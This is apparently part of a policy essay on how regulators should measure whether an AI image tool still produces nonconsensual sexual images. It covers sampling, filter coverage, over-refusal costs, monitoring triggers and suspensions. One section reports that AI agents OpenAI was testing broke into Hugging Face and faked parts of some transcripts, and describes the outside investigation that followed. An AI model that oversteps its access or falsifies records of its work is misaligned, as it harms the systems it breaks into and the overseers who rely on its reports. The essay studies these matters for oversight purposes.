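| Part of the file | Claim it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The harm defined, and every surface listed | The other figures are about the right thing | A narrow definition or a missing surface improves every later figure |
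| The cause | The company repaired what was broken | The harm may have a second cause |
| The rate before the fix, with its total | How big the problem was | A baseline from the worst day exaggerates the improvement |
| The rate after it, measured the same way, with an interval | How far the harm fell | Users may have lost interest for other reasons |
| Tests on unseen variants | The fix works on more than the known requests | Testers may be less inventive than users |
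| What the model can do with safeguards off | What a thief or a failed filter would release | A low score may mean that the testers gave up early |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | The fix is bearable, so the company is likely to keep it | The harmless requests may be too easy |
| An independent check with real access | The company's figures are right | Outsiders may see only what the company selects |
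| Monitoring, with a date and a trigger for reopening the case | The fix lasts | The trigger may be too high ever to go off |
| What the company did for the people harmed | Existing damage has shrunk | Totals hide the people whom the company failed to help |

### A weak answer

In the earlier example of the company with the image tool, users reach the tool through an app, an account on the company's social network and an API for other developers. In January the tool made 100 million pictures, about 100,000 of them sexual pictures of real people. In April the regulator asks whether the harm has stopped.

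The company replies that it has removed 10,000 posts, banned 2,000 accounts, blocked 300,000 requests and sent 300 reports to the police. It installed a new filter in February. Its engineers have rerun every request the newspapers quoted, and the tool refused them all.

Even if all of this is true, the regulator can't tell whether the tool made 100 or 90,000 sexual pictures of real people in March. The company hasn't said which surfaces have the filter. The rerun is the best evidence in the reply, but it covers only requests the engineers already knew about. The Amsterdam judge found the same weakness in xAI's test.

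### A sufficient answer

In a better reply, the company sends the regulator its definition of a violation before anyone counts anything. A picture is a violation if it is realistic and shows an identifiable person nude, in underwear or in a sexual pose, unless there is evidence that the person agreed. The company includes underwear because many of the complaints were about it. The company then lists the three surfaces and the outside apps that use the API.

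The engineers find two faults. The old filter checked the words a user typed but not the uploaded photograph, and the editing button on the social media account bypassed the filter. To test whether these faults caused the pictures, the engineers put each one back into a private copy of the tool and run the copy on photographs of consenting volunteers. The tool produces the pictures again each time, which is much better evidence of the cause than a plausible explanation.

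Next, reviewers judge 50,000 random pictures from each surface for January, using stored logs, and the same number for April. They don't know which month a picture comes from. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Surface | Violations found, January | Estimated total, January | Violations found, April | Estimated total, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 25 | 30,000 (19,000–44,000) | 2 | 2,200 (300–7,900) |
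| Social media account | 300 | 60,000 (53,000–67,000) | 5 | 500 (200–1,200) |
| API | 17 | 10,200 (5,900–16,300) | 16 | 9,600 (5,500–15,600) |

The total fell by 88%, from about 100,000 to about 12,300. Publishing only this figure would have hidden the lack of progress on the API, where almost nothing changed because nobody had connected the new filter. The company reports the gap, connects the filter in May and samples the API again in June. This time reviewers find three violations in the sample, which works out to about 1,800 pictures a month. If the other two surfaces held steady, the total in June was about 4,500.

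The mistake also helps show what caused the fall. If users had lost interest in such pictures, the API's rate should have dropped in the spring too. It stayed level until the API got the filter, so the filter probably caused most of the improvement elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because other developers' customers may behave differently from the company's own.

Reviewers miss some violations, and at such low rates a few misses matter. To measure this, the company mixes 200 known violations, made with volunteers, into the queue of pictures. Reviewers catch 188 of them, or 94%, so the corrected total is about 4,800 a month.

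Outside testers then write 1,000 new requests. January's version of the tool produces a picture for 65% of them, and June's version does for 3%. With the safeguards off, both versions produce a picture for 95%. The company doesn't claim that the model has lost the ability to make these pictures, and it explains how it protects the weights from theft.

The repair has raised the share of harmless requests that the tool refuses from 1% to 3%. If users make 90 million such requests a month, that is 1.8 million more refusals. The repair has prevented about 96,000 sexual pictures a month, so the tool refuses about 19 extra harmless requests for each picture prevented. From these figures, the regulator can judge whether the repair is proportionate, and the company can see what it would gain and lose by loosening the filter.

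For monitoring, the company and the regulator agree on a maximum violation rate of 0.01% on each surface, which is five violations in a sample of 50,000. The company repeats the sample every month, and the case reopens if reviewers find 10 or more violations on any surface. That would happen in about 3% of samples if the true rate were exactly at the limit, and in 93% if it were three times the limit. The case also reopens if a new model fails the old tests. Otherwise the regulator closes it after a year.

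The last part concerns the people in the pictures. The company deletes its stored copies, disables shared links and blocks any upload that matches a known picture. It opens a form for people who think they are victims. By June, 1,900 people have asked for removals. The company took the pictures down within 48 hours for 1,850 of them and explains what went wrong for the other 50. It also reports how many people saw the pictures before they were removed.

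The evidence should include counts. Removals are a fair measure of help for victims when the company also reports the number of requests, the time it took to act on them and the views the content received. A sudden change in filter hits is a reason to take an extra sample, so filter hits belong with the monitoring. Bans and police reports record what the company did about offenders. None of these counts can replace the samples from January, April and June.

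### Who has asked for these things

Canada's Privacy Commissioner asked for an independent yearly audit with statistics on effectiveness, which covers much of the evidence a regulator should demand. American state attorneys general have asked for other parts of it.

In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, they accepted that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume of images, but demanded assurances that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced". These are good tests because they correspond to a lower rate, monitoring over time and coverage of every surface. However, assurances are weak evidence that a company has met them, because it can give assurances without data. The attorneys general also wanted xAI to eliminate the existing images and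 let users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures.

A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), and wanted commitments by 16 January. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published, they asked companies to:

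- recall a product if they could not stem its dangerous outputs
- accept outside audits that state and federal regulators could review
- let academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish without the company's approval
- keep a public log of incidents and of the specific changes made in response
- tell users directly if they had been exposed to harmful outputs.

The letter is strong on independence and on the people harmed, but much weaker on measurement. The attorneys general asked companies to publish complaint statistics, but not how often a chatbot gave harmful replies before and after a fix. Complaints are a particularly poor measure of flattery, because people tend to like it and are less likely to complain.

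Davy argues that a social network that calls its moderation effective should have to publish precision, recall and prevalence as proof. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group and the Integrity Institute have made similar demands. Davy's proposal wouldn't require amending the law, because the largest platforms already have to publish yearly risk reports and could include the figures there. Researchers may also be able to get some of the figures under the DSA's data access rules.

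Bowen and colleagues argue most clearly for the tests with safeguards off, and add that government institutes should run them under strict security. At a minimum, they would accept a company disclosing only whether its model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance.

None of these proposals covers all the evidence a regulator needs. The precision figures Davy calls for would show how much innocent material a social network removes. But the demands on AI companies described above don't include the number of harmless requests that a fix blocks, perhaps because people who ask for evidence after a scandal are mostly thinking about its victims. Without that number, a regulator can't tell a good filter from one that refuses nearly everything.

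### What outside access looked like at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about what the team could and could not see.

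METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read records that companies rarely show anyone, including the agents' unedited reasoning. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI at first gave the team about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers questioned how OpenAI had assembled the set, the company eventually provided nearly 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, selected by a simpler and broader search. METR writes that the additional transcripts greatly strengthened its findings. A regulator should therefore let outsiders ask for more data after seeing the first batch.

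The investigation was also strictly limited to seven questions that the two sides had agreed on. The team could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems itself. The researchers had so much to read that they relied on AI agents, which made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. The agents under investigation had also faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the evidence was not fully reliable.

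Most importantly, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company released its own 37-page account on the same day, including a plan to strengthen the security of its research systems. Nobody had asked METR to check that plan. METR's work is therefore good evidence about the cause, but it does not show whether the harm can recur.

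METR considers its investigation an excellent precedent, and for access to raw records it was. But it admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The arrangement creates this pressure, because an investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. A reader who commented on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and compared them with the access the NTSB gets after an accident. The commenter suggested that if companies won't grant such access, the law should require it above a set level of severity. That seems right for the worst incidents, but a smaller check commissioned by the regulator would be enough for an ordinary filter failure.

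### Objections

A large company can afford this kind of review, but a start-up might not be able to. The invented company's reviewers judged 350,000 pictures. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 2,900 hours, which would cost under $120,000 even at $40 an hour. Monthly monitoring would keep about eight people busy.

A small firm doesn't need as large a sample, however, if the regulator cares about the number of victims. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a company whose tool makes *N* pictures a month can rule out more than 1,000 violations if reviewers find none in a random sample of

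*n* = 3 × *N* ÷ 1,000

The sample would be 300,000 pictures for a tool that makes 100 million a month, and 3,000 for one that makes a million. A single reviewer could judge 3,000 pictures in 25 hours. The regulator could also supply the test requests so that each firm doesn't have to write its own. The formula doesn't help a small firm whose tool mostly produces abuse, because even a tiny sample will be full of violations.

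Failure rates reveal little about how a filter works, so including them in the file would expose few secrets. Requests that still get past the filter are more sensitive, and the regulator should keep those private until the company has blocked them. METR's investigation offers a way to handle redactions. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, but METR could state on the cover whether anything important to its conclusions was missing.

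Privacy is a harder problem, because measuring the rate requires strangers to look at intimate pictures of people who never agreed to it and who may feel that the company is harming them again. The Canadian Commissioner wanted monitoring to protect privacy but did not say how. One reviewer could judge the body with the face blurred, while another judges from the face alone whether the person looks real. Reviewers can also discard each picture after recording the label.

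Companies that know the test will tune the tool to it. After Offlimits told the companies that Grok could still undress people, the companies' lawyers asked for the exact prompts, the account and the results. This was reasonable, because engineers can't easily close a gap that nobody describes to them. But once a company has the prompts, the regulator can't use them to measure how well the tool refuses others. The regulator should hand over some of the prompts that got through and keep the rest for the next round of testing. Tuning is much less of a problem for the samples from real use, because the company can improve those figures only by changing what users get or by falsifying the labels. The hidden violations and the outside check are there to catch false labels.

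**No fix stops all abuse.** Kiprinform's *Dutch court orders xAI and Grok to stop generating nonconsensual undressing images* reports that xAI's lawyers told the Amsterdam court the company could not stop all abuse and shouldn't be punished for what malicious users do. Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, replied outside court that "the burden is on the company". These positions are compatible, because a company that can't stop all abuse can still bear the burden of showing how close it has come. xAI weakened its argument by insisting that the pictures were impossible to generate, since a single counterexample was enough to refute that.

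The most serious objection to demanding this evidence is that regulators don't have the staff to read it. Offlimits went to court partly because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. It had a ruling 50 days after its first formal demand, while the Canadian investigation took almost five months. The judge had a narrower question, but the difference is still large. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has, and requiring evidence that nobody reads would add another unenforced rule.

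Regulators can't audit every company, so the files should be short and share one format. Most of the invented company's case fits in one table and a page of text. One trained official could check whether the file covers all the surfaces, whether the two rates use the same definition and whether the intervals overlap. The regulator could then choose a few files at random for a full outside audit, which the company would pay for, with heavy penalties for false figures. Financial regulators and tax offices work in much the same way.

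### Who should set the acceptable rate?

The hypothetical regulator accepted 0.01%, but someone has to set that threshold. Bowen and colleagues describe their own cut-offs for dangerous knowledge and compliance as arbitrary, and the EU's ban on nudification tools does not define "sufficiently". If the company chooses, it will probably pick a rate it already meets. Victims' groups have good reason to ask for zero, but a regulator that adopts zero can never close a case. Judges can settle disputes case by case, but they usually lack the data to compare tools.

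The regulator is the best choice to set the limit, provided that it hears from both the company and the people at risk, and sets it before seeing the company's results. It should limit the total number of violations as well as the rate. At 100 million pictures a month, a rate of 0.01% allows 10,000 violations, and at ten times as many pictures it would allow 100,000. The limit should also depend on how severe the harm is. For child abuse images, any confirmed case should lead to an investigation, and the regulator should use the rate only to check whether the safeguards are getting worse.

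Such a number need not make any abuse acceptable if the law uses it only to decide when the regulator stops supervising a company closely. Officials may fear otherwise, but every picture below the limit would still be illegal, the user who requested it could still face prosecution, and the victim could still sue.

The Amsterdam order shows the danger of not setting a permitted rate of violations. Under it, a company that measured 4,500 violations a month would be proving its own breach every day. After 100 days it would reach the €10 million cap, and further failures would add no penalty under that order. Until then, its lawyers would have good reason to advise against taking samples. This is hardly the judge's fault, since xAI had offered no rate to discuss. But a regulator that wants honest measurements should punish companies for exceeding a set limit, hiding results or not measuring at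 all, and be more lenient with those that find a problem and report it.

### When to suspend a product

Malaysia and Indonesia had suspended access to Grok by 11 January without waiting for evidence, according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). At that point, xAI's main public measure was to limit @Grok's image tool to paying users, which France's AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, called "a scam". The Canadian Commissioner recommended a suspension but could not order one.

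The case for suspension is strongest when the harm is severe and hard to undo, and the company can't say how often it happens. xAI had no figure for its standalone service, so the Commissioner's recommendation was reasonable. Without a suspension, people who never used the product bear the harm while the regulator waits for evidence. Suspension is hardest to justify when a government blocks a whole chatbot because of its image tool, since users also lose its help with homework and translation.

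A regulator can suspend part of a product instead of all of it. In January, about one in 170 pictures from the invented company's social media account was a violation, compared with one in 2,000 from the app and one in 2,900 from the API. Turning off the account's image tool would have stopped 60% of the harm but only 10% of the pictures, although some users would have switched to the app. Turning off only the editing of photographs of people, on all three surfaces, might have prevented most of the rest. The regulator could order such a suspension within a day and then give the company a few weeks to produce the file.

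A regulator that suspends a service should also say in advance what will end the suspension. Marketing-Interactive's *Discord ban lifted in the Philippines* reports that the country lifted its temporary ban on the chat platform after talks about child protection and cooperation with the authorities, and that Discord committed to stronger child safety. Commitments may be all that a government can get quickly, but the Canadian Commissioner found the same kind of evidence from xAI insufficient.

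Asking for results instead is difficult when the feature is switched off, because there is no output to sample. The company can solve this by reopening the feature to a random 1% of users. In the invented example, those users would make about 50,000 pictures in two weeks, which is a full sample. Reviewers would find about five violations if the repair worked and about 300 if it had failed completely. In the second case, the regulator could switch the feature off again before it returned to producing 60,000 violations a month.
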